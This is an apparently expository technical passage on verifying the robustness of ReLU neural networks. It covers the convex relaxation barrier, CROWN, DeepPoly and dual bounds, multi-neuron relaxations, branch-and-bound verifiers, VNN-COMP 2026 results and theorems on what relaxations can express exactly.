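The lower line doesn't have to be parallel to the upper one. In CROWN, which Zhang, Weng and colleagues presented in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018), the lower line has slope 1 if u ≥ −l and slope 0 otherwise. DeepPoly, which Singh and colleagues published in January 2019, follows almost the same rule. Both choose the slope that leaves the smaller area between the two lines, which is u(u − l)/2 for slope 0 and −l(u − l)/2 for slope 1. For l = −0.3 and u = 1.7, these areas are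 1.7 and 0.3, so both verifiers choose slope 1. Keeping both lower lines would restore the triangle, but Singh and colleagues avoided this because the number of constraints could grow rapidly as the analysis moved through the layers.

| Method | Lower limit for an unstable ReLU | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | z ≥ 0 | z ≤ u |
| Fast-Lin, DeepZ | z ≥ αẑ with α = u/(u − l) | sloping side |
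| Wong and Kolter | z ≥ αẑ with any α from 0 to 1, usually u/(u − l) | sloping side |
| CROWN, DeepPoly | z ≥ ẑ or z ≥ 0, whichever leaves less area | sloping side |
| Optimal relaxation | z ≥ ẑ and z ≥ 0 together | sloping side |

Minimising the area is a rule of thumb, and it can backfire. The next table gives lower bounds on z₁ + z₂ in the two-neuron network:

| Region | Intervals | Fast-Lin, DeepZ | CROWN, DeepPoly | Triangles | True minimum |
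|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| centre (0.7, 0), radius 0.5 | 0 | 0.34 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| centre (0.1, 0), radius 1 | 0 | −0.945 | −1.8 | 0 | 0 |

In the second row, l = −1.9 and u = 2.1, so slope 1 gives a slightly smaller area than slope 0. But the worst case is at x₁ = −0.9, where both neurons are off and slope 0 would have been exact. Even intervals give a tighter bound in this row. The triangles are necessarily at least as tight as every other method in both rows.

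On real networks the adaptive slope usually helps. Zhang and colleagues compared CROWN with Fast-Lin on 100 test images per network, measuring the largest radius each method could certify against one randomly chosen rival class. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, the average radius in the maximum norm rose from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network it rose from 0.0013 to 0.0017. These are gains of 21% and 26%, though CROWN took about twice as long to run. CROWN also handles the sigmoid, tanh and arctan functions, which it bounds with lines that touch the curve.

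The main advantage of these methods is speed. Weng and colleagues reported that on small networks, Fast-Lin certified between a third and a half of the exact safe radius and ran more than 10,000 times as fast as the complete verifier Reluplex. On larger networks, its radii were usually within about 10% of those from methods based on linear programming, and always within 35%, while it ran 33 to 14,000 times as fast. The similarity of the radii was an early sign that solving the relaxation more carefully might not help much.

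### The relaxed problem and its dual have the same value

Two theorems of Salman and colleagues show that duality makes the bound neither looser nor tighter. The dual of the relaxation gives the same bound as the relaxation itself, so a verifier that solves the relaxation directly has no advantage in tightness. The dual of the exact problem, which keeps the real ReLUs, also gives no tighter bound than the relaxation.

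The first theorem extends strong duality from linear programs to the whole framework, including curved limits. If σ₋ and σ₊ have bounded slopes on [l, u], the best multipliers give a bound equal to the relaxed problem's minimum.

The textbook proof for convex problems relies on Slater's condition, which requires a point that satisfies the nonlinear constraints with strict inequality. Verification problems can violate it. Suppose a neuron's input lies between −1 and 1, its output z feeds a second neuron with input z − 1, and a verifier has restricted the second neuron's input to between 0 and 1. Then z must equal 1, which is possible only at a corner of the first neuron's triangle where the upper and lower bounds on z meet, so no allowed point satisfies both bounds strictly. Such restrictions arise when a verifier splits a problem into cases according to whether a neuron is on or off.

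Salman and colleagues gave a proof that doesn't need the condition. They shifted every constraint by a small amount and showed, layer by layer, that the minimum can fall by at most a constant times the size of the shift. A minimum that changes this smoothly always has multipliers that match it.

### Keeping the exact ReLU in the dual gains nothing

*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* starts from the exact problem, without the triangle relaxation, and attaches Lagrange multipliers directly to the network's equations. The second theorem proves that the best bound from this dual equals the barrier, so this approach does not avoid the looseness of the relaxation.

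The two-neuron network shows why. To bound the largest value of z₁ + z₂, we let the solver choose the neurons' inputs ẑ₁ and ẑ₂ separately from the pixels, and use multipliers μ₁ and μ₂ to charge it for any mismatch. The bound is the sum of three separate maxima:

- the largest value of μ₁(x₁ + x₂) + μ₂(x₁ − x₂), for x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1
- the largest value of max(ẑ₁, 0) − μ₁ẑ₁, for ẑ₁ between −2 and 2
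- the largest value of max(ẑ₂, 0) − μ₂ẑ₂, for ẑ₂ between −2 and 2

For any actual input, ẑ₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ẑ₂ = x₁ − x₂, so the multiplier terms cancel and leave z₁ + z₂. The sum of the maxima is therefore a valid upper bound for any μ₁ and μ₂. Setting μ₁ = μ₂ = 0 gives maxima of 0, 2 and 2, which add up to the interval bound of 4. Setting both to 0.5 makes each maximum 1 and the bound 3, and setting both to 1 gives a bound of 6. No choice of multipliers gives a bound below 3, which is also the bound from the triangle relaxation.

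This calculation uses exact ReLUs but gains nothing from them, because it maximizes over each neuron separately. The expression max(ẑ, 0) − μẑ is a linear function of the neuron's input and output. A linear function has the same maximum over a set as over the set's convex hull, so replacing the ReLU's graph with the triangle would change none of the three numbers, whatever the multipliers. At μ = 0.5, each neuron's term reaches its maximum of 1 at both ẑ = −2 and ẑ = 2. The linear program's false solution, with an output of 1.5 from an input of 1, is a weighted average of these same two corners.

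*A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* had already proved this equivalence for ReLU networks in March 2018. Salman and colleagues extended it to other activation functions, including the sigmoid, tanh, step functions, polynomials and max pooling over non-overlapping windows, which outputs the largest input in each window. The general proof uses the fact that a function has the same Fenchel conjugate as the greatest convex function below it. The proof requires that no two outputs of an activation layer share an input, because otherwise the best relaxation may not separate into bounds on individual outputs.

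A better dual of this kind, or a better search for multipliers, therefore can't pass the barrier, but it can get closer in a limited time. The dual in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* is convex and has no constraints on its multipliers, so standard methods can improve it steadily, whereas Wong and Kolter's search over slopes is not convex. *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020) introduced another dual that, starting from any multipliers for the earlier one, gives a bound at least as tight.

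### Solving the tightest linear program

The theorems don't establish how far the barrier is from a network's true robustness. If the gap were small, researchers would only need faster ways to reach the barrier. Salman and colleagues therefore computed the barrier for ReLU networks, which took more computation than any practical verifier could use.

They first solved linear programs to find the lower and upper limits of every hidden neuron. They worked layer by layer because each layer's triangles depend on the limits of earlier layers. They then solved one more program for each rival class. They estimated that ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons would require about 100,000 programs at ten seconds each, or 11 days on one processor. Their experiments took roughly 100 million jobs on a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes.

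They compared the result with Algorithm 1, which they call the greedy bound, with PGD attacks, and with the exact solver of Tjeng and colleagues. The table gives error rates on the MNIST test set for networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. The exact solver was limited to one hour per image. Where it ran out of time on some images, the table gives the range in which the true error must lie.

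| Training | Radius ε | Clean error | PGD error | Exact solver | Tightest linear program | Greedy bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.02 | 2.05% | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| ordinary | 0.03 | 2.05% | 20.37% | 20.43–48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| ordinary | 0.05 | 2.05% | 53.37% | 53.37–94.04% | 97.95% | 99.39% |
| on PGD attacks | 0.03 | 1.53% | 4.17% | 4.18–5.78% | 10.04% | 13.40% |
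| on PGD attacks | 0.05 | 1.62% | 6.06% | 6.11–11.38% | 23.29% | 33.09% |
| on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 3.33% | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| on the dual bound | 0.1 | 4.09% | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| on the dual bound | 0.2 | 15.72% | 33.85% | 36.33% | 37.50% | 41.67% |
| on the dual bound | 0.3 | 39.22% | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |
| on the dual bound | 0.4 | 67.97% | 81.85% | 83.17% | 83.62% | 87.89% |

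For the network trained on PGD attacks at ε = 0.1, the true error is at most 34.37%, but no method in the framework can certify an error below 61.59%. Solving every program exactly lowered the greedy bound by about ten percentage points, which still left it at least 27 points above the true error. Relaxing neurons one at a time therefore accounts for at least 73% of the greedy bound's excess over the true error, and the shortcuts in Algorithm 1 account for the rest. A network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, also trained on PGD attacks, gave a similar result, with a true error of at most 30.81% and a barrier of 60.14%.

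For the networks trained on the dual bound, by contrast, the barrier is less than three points above the true error at ε = 0.1 and only 0.32 points above it at ε = 0.3. At ε = 0.3, the tightest linear program removes 95% of the greedy bound's excess, so nearly all the looseness comes from the shortcuts rather than from relaxing neurons one at a time. But the ε = 0.3 network has a clean error of 39.22%, so an accurate certificate for it is of little use, as Salman and colleagues acknowledged.

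### Certified radii on larger networks

Salman and colleagues also searched for the largest radius that each method could certify around an image, and for the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example. The true safe radius lies between the two. This let them test convolutional networks and networks with nine hidden layers, but the programs took so long that they used only ten images from each dataset. The table gives average radii for some of the networks:

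| Dataset and network | Training | Greedy bound | Tightest linear program | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | on PGD attacks | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| MNIST, small convolutional | on the dual bound | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 |
| MNIST, nine layers of 500 | on PGD attacks | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | ordinary | 0.007 | 0.008 | 0.020 |
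| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | on PGD attacks | 0.024 | 0.028 | 0.038 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | on the dual bound | 0.067 | 0.078 | 0.157 |

For MNIST networks that were not trained for certification, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was typically 1.5 to 5 times the radius certified by the tightest linear program. For networks trained on the dual bound, the ratio was below 1.5. For networks with random weights, it was about 2 to 4.

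On CIFAR-10 the ratios ranged from about 1.3 to 2.1, and training on the dual bound did not reduce them. One likely reason is that the search goes well beyond the radius used in training, where training did not encourage neurons to stay stable. The small CIFAR-10 network was trained at 8/255, or about 0.031, while the linear program certified an average radius of 0.078.

These measurements are weaker evidence than the error rates. The averages are rough because they cover only ten images per network. The exact radius, which lies between the two measured ones, is unknown, so some of the gap may come from adversarial examples that PGD missed. Salman and colleagues also searched for the linear program's radius only to a precision of 5% of the greedy radius. For the small MNIST network trained on the dual bound, the reported improvement is exactly 5%, a single step of the search. The tightest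 program may therefore be slightly better than the table suggests, though not by enough to close gaps of 50% or more.

### What the barrier rules out

Salman and colleagues concluded that there seems to be an "inherent barrier" to tight verification by these methods. They proved that the limit exists for a whole class of methods, but their claim that it is far from the exact answer rests on measurements. The measurements that include exact answers cover fully connected MNIST networks with at most 500 hidden neurons, far smaller than the networks researchers were already training for certification.

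The barrier also applies only when the limits l and u come from the same kind of relaxation. The third neuron in the earlier example, with input z₁ + z₂ − 2.5, is always off, but the triangles allow its input to reach 0.5. An exact solver for this one neuron would show that the input never exceeds −0.5, so the verifier could treat the neuron as stable. The triangles in later layers would then give a tighter bound than the barrier allows. The theorems don't limit exact solvers, semidefinite relaxations and several other approaches, because these lie outside the framework.

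However, they face a different limit. Weng and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method can always certify a radius within a factor of about ln n of the true one, where n is the number of neurons. Their proof covers attacks limited by the total size of all pixel changes, not by the largest single change. Like the earlier hardness results, it applies only to worst-case networks.

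The barrier applies to verifying a given network, but certified training can choose the network. Salman and colleagues noted that a training method might find networks on which a layerwise relaxation is accurate, and cited interval training as an example. The results of Gowal and colleagues support this. On their MNIST network at ε = 0.3, intervals alone left only 16 more of the 10,000 test images uncertified than the exact verifier did. Since intervals belong to the framework, the barrier accounts for at most 16 uncertified images on that network.

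The barrier is a serious obstacle to certifying an existing network. It matters to someone who can train a new one only if keeping the relaxation accurate reduces clean accuracy too much. The reduction was small on MNIST but large on CIFAR-10, where the same kind of training at ε = 8/255 gave a clean error of about 50%.

### Three sources of looseness

Salman and colleagues traced the gap to three features of the framework.

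The relaxation of each neuron allows its input to be anywhere between l and u, regardless of what the other neurons in the layer receive. This causes all the looseness in the two-neuron network. The triangles don't account for how neurons depend on the same pixels, although later layers do.

**Errors that build up across layers.** As the example with a third neuron showed, loose limits in one layer enlarge the triangles in the next. The measured radii fit this explanation. For PGD-trained MNIST networks with 100 neurons per layer, the radius found by PGD was typically about 1.5 times the tightest certified radius when the network had two hidden layers, and 2.8 times when it had nine.

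The convex relaxation replaces the graph of each unstable ReLU with a triangle. A single triangle doesn't loosen the bound on the margin if the margin depends only on that neuron's output, because the margin's extreme values are then at corners of the triangle that the real ReLU reaches. The bound becomes loose when many triangles combine.

A verifier can get past the barrier by relaxing several neurons jointly, or by relaxing a ReLU together with the weights that feed it, as *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* does. It can also split unstable neurons into on and off cases, which removes their triangle relaxations but multiplies the number of problems to solve.

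Layerwise relaxations were still the starting point for verification in 2026. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes leading verifiers that bound a neuron's output from above with the triangle's sloping side and from below with a line of adjustable slope, and split neurons when the bound is too loose. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) bounds most neurons individually and adds joint constraints only for a small, carefully chosen group, because computing them for every neuron takes too long.

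## Relaxations that pass the barrier, and what each can express

A verifier can pass the convex relaxation barrier by relaxing a neuron together with all its inputs, relaxing several neurons jointly, or splitting neurons into cases.

### Relaxing a neuron over all its inputs

In the two-neuron network with x₁ and x₂ between −1 and 1, the first neuron computes z₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0). Its triangle depends on the pixels only through their sum. If we treat z₁ as a function of both pixels instead, the smallest convex region around its graph has two upper limits, and so does the region for z₂:

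z₁ ≤ 1 + x₁,  z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂,  z₂ ≤ 1 + x₁,  z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂

The sloping side of the first triangle, z₁ ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of the two limits on z₁. Adding z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ to z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂ gives z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, which is the exact maximum, while the triangles allow 3. The new limits are also exact on the region with centre (0.5, 0) and radius 0.5, where the true maximum is 2 and the triangles allow 2.25.

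Ross Anderson and colleagues described this region in 2018, as part of a mixed-integer program. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* gives a formula for its inequalities that needs no extra variables. Take a neuron z = max(w·x + b, 0) with positive weights, whose inputs xᵢ lie between Lᵢ and Uᵢ. (For a negative weight, Lᵢ and Uᵢ change places.) Choose a set I of inputs, and let ℓ(I) be the value of w·x + b when the inputs in I are at their lower limits and all others are at their upper limits. If ℓ(I) is at least zero, but lowering one more input h would make it negative, then

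z ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − Lᵢ) + ℓ(I) · (xₕ − Lₕ)/(Uₕ − Lₕ),  summed over the inputs i in I

For the first neuron, choosing I = {x₂} and h = x₁ gives ℓ(I) = 0 and the limit z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂.

The number of such inequalities can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, from at most two for a neuron with two inputs to as many as 1,260 with ten and about 5 × 10³⁰ with 100. A verifier can quickly find the one that a given false solution violates most, so it never has to list them all. It sorts the inputs by the fraction of the way each lies from Lᵢ to Uᵢ, smallest first, and adds them to I in that order until the next input would make ℓ(I) negative. That input becomes h.

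The linear program for the triangles has a false solution at x = (1, 0), with both neurons at 1.5. There x₁ is at its upper limit and x₂ is halfway between its limits, so x₂ enters I first and x₁ becomes h. This gives the bounds z₁ ≤ 1 + x₂ and z₂ ≤ 1 − x₂. Both bounds equal 1 at this point, so they rule out the false solution's values of 1.5. Solving the program again with these bounds gives the exact answer.

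### Two meanings of "single-neuron"

This method still relaxes one neuron at a time, and *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* calls it a single-neuron relaxation. Salman and colleagues' barrier concerns a narrower class, where each activation function's relaxation depends only on that function's own input ẑ. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) uses "single-neuron" in this narrower sense and lists the method as multi-neuron, so its impossibility results for single-neuron relaxations don't apply to the method. From here on, "single-neuron" has the narrower meaning.

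The tightened relaxation can also be looser than the triangle if it leaves out the pre-activation bounds. The new limits prove that z₁ + z₂ ≤ 2, so the third neuron, max(z₁ + z₂ − 2.5, 0), is always off. But if we relax it using only the separate ranges of z₁ and z₂, from 0 to 2, the formula still allows an output of 0.75. De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) pointed out this problem in *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* and put the bounds back.

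### More certified images, at a price

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* tests two verifiers built on the new inequalities. OptC2V solves the triangle linear program, then runs three rounds of adding the most violated inequality for each neuron and solving again. FastC2V starts from the two lines per neuron that CROWN and DeepPoly use. After one backward pass, it computes the false solution, replaces upper lines with new inequalities that the solution violates, and runs the pass again.

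The table gives the number of images certified among the first 1,000 test images and the average time per image. The two fully connected networks and the small MNIST network were trained in the ordinary way. The large MNIST network was trained with DiffAI, and the CIFAR-10 network was trained on PGD attacks. The last row counts the correctly classified images on which a gradient attack failed. This count is an upper limit on the number of images any verifier could certify.

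| Method | MNIST, 6 layers of 100, ε = 0.026 | MNIST, 9 layers of 200, ε = 0.015 | MNIST, small convolutional, ε = 0.12 | MNIST, large convolutional, ε = 0.3 | CIFAR-10, small convolutional, ε = 2/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPoly | 160 (0.7 s) | 259 (5.6 s) | 162 (0.9 s) | 652 (7.4 s) | 359 (2.8 s) |
| FastC2V | 279 (8.7 s) | 392 (57 s) | 274 (5.3 s) | 691 (16 s) | 390 (15 s) |
| Triangle linear program | 201 (51 s) | 307 (47 min) | 242 (23 s) | 743 (25 s) | 373 (38 s) |
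| OptC2V | 429 (137 s) | 528 (58 min) | 436 (55 s) | 771 (102 s) | 398 (105 s) |
| kPoly | 441 | 506 | 347 | 736 | 399 |
| Attack failed | 842 | 911 | 746 | 831 | 482 |

FastC2V certified more images than the triangle linear program, in less time, on every network except the large convolutional one. One well-chosen upper line per neuron therefore often certified more than the whole triangle. OptC2V certified more than twice as many images as the triangle program on the first network, and took 1.2 to 4.1 times as long across the networks in the table. Many images still remained undecided, as OptC2V closed between 23% and 46% of the gap between the triangle program and the attack across all seven networks.

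De Palma and colleagues sped up the calculation by solving the dual. Each inequality has a multiplier in the dual, so there are exponentially many multipliers, but nearly all of them can stay at zero. Their Active Set solver begins with the multipliers of the ordinary relaxation and adds new ones only for the inequalities that the current solution violates most. Its memory use grows as it adds multipliers. A second solver, Saddle Point, needs memory proportional to the size of the network but searches fewer combinations. Both solvers run on graphics cards and can stop at any time with a valid bound. De Palma and colleagues reported better bounds than a commercial solver in about a tenth of the time.

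### Relaxing several neurons jointly

Relaxing each neuron over all its inputs still ignores how the outputs of different neurons depend on one another. Take three pixels between −1 and 1 and the neurons

z₁ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0),  z₂ = max(x₂ − x₃, 0),  z₃ = max(x₃ − x₁, 0)

The three outputs always add up to the largest pixel minus the smallest, which is at most 2. But at x = (0, 0, 0), the relaxation allows every neuron to output 1. Each neuron reaches this value by averaging an input that makes it output 2 with one that makes it output 0, and no single pair of inputs works for all three neurons. The relaxation therefore bounds the sum by 3, as the triangles do.

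A multi-neuron relaxation encloses the outputs of a group of neurons in one convex region. Singh, Ganvir and colleagues introduced the first, k-ReLU, in 2019. It relaxes up to k unstable neurons in a layer together. Relaxing all three neurons above together gives the exact maximum of 2 if the verifier has the joint range of their inputs. Relaxing them in pairs still gives 3. If the verifier has only a separate range for each input, the joint region is no smaller than the separate triangles, whatever the size of the group.

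| Quantity to maximise | True maximum | Triangles | Each neuron over all its inputs | Unstable neurons jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ + z₂ in the two-neuron network | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| z₁ + z₂ + z₃ in the three-neuron network | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0), with pixels from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.5 |

The last row has only one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU has no others to combine it with and gives the same bound as the triangle. Neither approach is always tighter, and a verifier could use both.

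Computation limits the size and number of the groups. A group of k neurons can have 2ᵏ on-off patterns, and the region has to enclose them all. A layer with 100 unstable neurons has 161,700 possible groups of three, so practical verifiers use only some of them. PRIMA, a 2022 successor to k-ReLU, also relaxes groups of neurons within a layer.

The kPoly row in the table comes from Singh, Ganvir and colleagues' verifier. It certified more than twice as many images as the triangle program on the first network, but slightly fewer on the network trained with DiffAI. Its average time per image ranged from 40 seconds to 8 minutes, on different hardware from the other methods. OptC2V certified more images than kPoly on five of the seven networks in the study.

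### Splitting neurons into cases

A verifier can also remove triangles by splitting an unstable neuron into two cases, on and off, because the neuron is linear in each. The verifier bounds both cases, drops any whose bound shows a positive margin, and splits the rest again. This method is called branch and bound, and with enough splits it can determine whether any given input is robust. The mixed-integer solvers that Tjeng and colleagues used work in a similar way.

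In the two-neuron network with b = 2.5, the triangles give a worst margin of −0.5. Splitting the first neuron leads to these cases:

- First neuron off: z₁ = 0 and z₂ is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
- First neuron on: the second neuron's triangle still allows z₁ + z₂ = 3, at x = (1, 1), so the verifier must split the second neuron too.
- Both on: z₁ + z₂ = 2x₁, which is at most 2, so the margin is at least 0.5.
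- First on, second off: z₁ + z₂ = x₁ + x₂, which is at most 2, so the margin is again at least 0.5.

The first split alone does not improve the overall bound, but the verifier certifies the network after bounding three final cases. The number of cases can double with each additional neuron that is split, so the verifier has to bound each case quickly.

β-CROWN does this with a backward pass instead of a linear program. Each split adds a condition, ẑ ≥ 0 or ẑ ≤ 0, and the method gives this condition its own multiplier β ≥ 0. In terms of Wong and Kolter's dual network, the rule for a split neuron becomes

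- ν = ν̂ + β, if the case has the neuron on
- ν = −β, if the case has the neuron off

With β = 0, these are the rules for stable neurons. The multiplier matters when the worst case found by ignoring the conditions violates one of them. Suppose the margin is b − z₁ + z₂, with the first neuron off and the second on, so that it equals b + x₁ − x₂. If we ignore the conditions, the margin can fall to b − 2, at x = (−1, 1). But that point violates the second neuron's condition, x₁ − x₂ ≥ 0. Setting β = 1 for that neuron gives ν̂ + β = −1 + 1 = 0, and the bound rises to b, which is exact.

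The verifier α,β-CROWN optimizes β and the free slopes α together by gradient ascent, and handles many cases in parallel on a GPU. It also adds inequalities called cutting planes, and uses mixed-integer programming on smaller networks. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, added a way to cut away parts of a case that are already proved safe. This reduced the total running time by more than half on problems about the stability of neural network controllers.

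### The verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020, and on standardised hardware since 2021. A tool gets 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer. The organisers rescale the points so that the best tool on each set of problems scores 100. α,β-CROWN has won every year since 2021, and Kolter was on its 2021 team.

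The table gives results for some of the tools in the main track of the 2026 competition, taken from *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The track had 3,373 problems in 24 sets, including problems about image classifiers, aircraft collision avoidance and controllers.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
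|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN settled 94% of the problems. Vibecheck, which came a close second, was new. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding tool, and it too combines bound propagation with branch and bound on a graphics card. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, had already observed that the best tools were converging on this design. α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 problems that year and NeuralSAT, in second place, 2,437, but the problems were different, so the totals don't measure progress.

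SuperSimple gives a rough idea of how much splitting neurons helps. It runs a PGD attack and then bounds the network with CROWN and optimised slopes, without splitting any neurons. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Some of that difference must have other causes, since SuperSimple ran without a graphics card and solved problems in fewer of the sets.

Branch and bound still runs out of time on networks trained to be certified. The 2026 problems include some from six such networks, on which α,β-CROWN was first run on all 10,000 test images for up to 1,000 seconds each. For the two CIFAR-10 networks trained at ε = 8/255, about 1.3% of the images remained undecided. At ε = 2/255, the figure was 6.58% for a standard network and 14.33% for a wider one. The standard network had higher certified accuracy, 66.04% against 60.28%, but so many images were undecided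 that these results do not establish which of the two is more robust.

### Functions that a relaxation can analyse exactly

All these methods take the network as given. Baader and colleagues asked more generally which functions have at least one network that a relaxation can bound without error. They studied continuous piecewise linear functions, which consist of finitely many flat pieces and are the functions that ReLU networks compute. They call a relaxation precise for a network if, for every box of inputs, its bounds equal the true minimum and maximum over that box.

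The same function can have one network that intervals bound exactly and another that they don't. Take the function that is 0 up to x = 0, rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays there. Two networks that compute it are

max(x, 0) − max(x − 1, 0)  and  1 − max(1 − max(x, 0), 0)

For x between −1 and 2, intervals bound the first network between −1 and 2 and the second between 0 and 1. The second bound is exact. In the second network, the inner ReLU cuts off everything below 0 and the outer one cuts off everything above 1. Baader and colleagues add up such steps to build any increasing piecewise linear function of one variable. Every step is lowest at the left end of the interval and highest at the right end, so adding the steps' ranges gives the exact range of their sum.

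Interval bounds fail on functions that switch between increasing and decreasing. Matthew Mirman, Maximilian Baader and Martin Vechev proved in 2021 that no ReLU network computes |x| in a way that makes interval bounds exact on every interval. For x between −1 and 1, intervals give the obvious network, max(x, 0) + max(−x, 0), an upper bound of 2. Triangles give the exact bound of 1, because their upper sides, (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, add up to 1. Baader and colleagues proved that triangles can be exact for every convex piecewise linear function of one variable, and so can DeepPoly's two-line bounds, which take less computation. For these functions, triangles give exact bounds on exponentially more networks than DeepPoly does.

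With two variables, even the triangle relaxation is not always enough. Baader and colleagues proved that no finite ReLU network computing max(x₁, x₂) has exact triangle bounds on every box. The result holds for networks with any skip connections, and it extends to every single-neuron relaxation because none is tighter than the triangle. This is surprising because max never decreases in either variable, so evaluating it at two corners of a box gives its exact range there.

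Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, showed that a modest multi-neuron relaxation succeeds for the maximum of two variables. They write the maximum as x₂ + max(x₁ − x₂, 0) and relax the single ReLU together with all the inputs to its layer. For pixels between 0 and 1, this adds the constraint max(x₁ − x₂, 0) ≤ 1 − x₂, so the maximum is at most 1. The formula for relaxing a neuron over all its inputs gives the same constraint. Mao and colleagues extended the result to any number of variables by nesting maxima.

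| Relaxation | Increasing functions of one variable | Convex functions of one variable | All functions of one variable | max(x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | yes | no | no | no |
| DeepPoly with a fixed lower slope of 0 or 1 | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Triangles | yes | yes | left open | no |
| Multi-neuron | yes | yes | yes | yes |

All entries refer to piecewise linear functions. "Yes" means that every function of that kind can be expressed by a network with exact bounds, and "left open" means that Baader and colleagues did not settle the question.

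### A barrier for multi-neuron relaxations

Mao and colleagues also proved that multi-neuron relaxations have their own barrier. Suppose a verifier encloses each whole layer in the smallest possible convex region, which is far more than any practical method does. For any convex input region with flat sides and any number T, there is still a ReLU network on which the verifier's bound is wrong by at least T.

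The earlier L-shaped set, formed by the outputs u₁ = max(x, 0) and u₂ = max(−x, 0) for x between −1 and 1, shows why. Any convex region that contains this set also contains the unreachable point (0.5, 0.5). If the later layers compute |u₁ − 0.5| + |u₂ − 0.5|, the true minimum is 0.5, but the relaxed minimum is 0, at (0.5, 0.5). Multiplying the output by a large enough constant makes this error as large as we like.

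Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't remove the problem. Mao and colleagues let the verifier enclose any fixed share of the layers at once, even 99%, short of all of them. They then insert layers that pass their inputs on unchanged between the two halves of the network, until no block of layers can link the halves and the error can again be arbitrarily large. The result also holds for the sigmoid and tanh, and Mao and colleagues checked their proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer verify every step. Like Salman and colleagues' barrier, these theorems concern the network as it stands. They don't establish how large the error is on trained networks.

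Mao and colleagues proved that for every ReLU network and every convex input region with flat sides, another network agrees with the first on that region and has exact bounds under the layerwise relaxation. They present this as something no single-neuron relaxation can do. But in their theorem the network can be chosen for one fixed region, while Baader and colleagues required exact bounds on every box, and for one fixed region even intervals are enough. In the two-neuron network, let s = z₁ + z₂, which lies in [0, 2]. Replacing s with 2 − max(2 − max(s, 0), 0) changes nothing on the region but tightens the interval bounds from [0, 4] to [0, 2]. This replacement requires already knowing the true range, so it doesn't help find it. The maximum function is better evidence that multi-neuron relaxations can express more, because one network for it has exact bounds on every box.

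Multi-neuron relaxations can also reduce the number of cases in branch and bound. Mao and colleagues compared two procedures that keep splitting into cases until their bounds are guaranteed to be exact. With a single-neuron relaxation, the procedure stops only when every neuron is stable. With the layerwise relaxation, it can stop as soon as the set of reachable values is convex at every layer. The layerwise procedure never needs more cases than the single-neuron one in the worst case, and sometimes needs exponentially fewer. The two-neuron network needs four cases with the single-neuron relaxation but only one with the layerwise relaxation, because its reachable outputs already form a convex triangle, with z₁ and z₂ at least 0 and their sum at most 2. However, each case takes much longer to bound with the layerwise relaxation, and the theorem does not account for that time.

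### Why limits on expressiveness affect training

Certified training can get around Salman and colleagues' barrier by finding a different network, but this doesn't work for Baader and colleagues' result on max(x₁, x₂), which covers every ReLU network that computes the function. If an accurate classifier needs this function, training on triangle bounds will either leave the bounds somewhat loose or produce a network that computes a different function. The same applies to |x| with interval bounds.

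It is unclear how much this reduces accuracy. Certified training needs good bounds only within the chosen radius of the data, not on every box, and a certificate only has to show that the margin is positive, not compute it exactly. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2020) also proves that for any continuous function on a closed and bounded region, and any error δ > 0, some finite ReLU network has interval bounds within δ of the function's true range on every box. So in principle, even interval bounds do not rule out any continuous classifier if a small error is acceptable.

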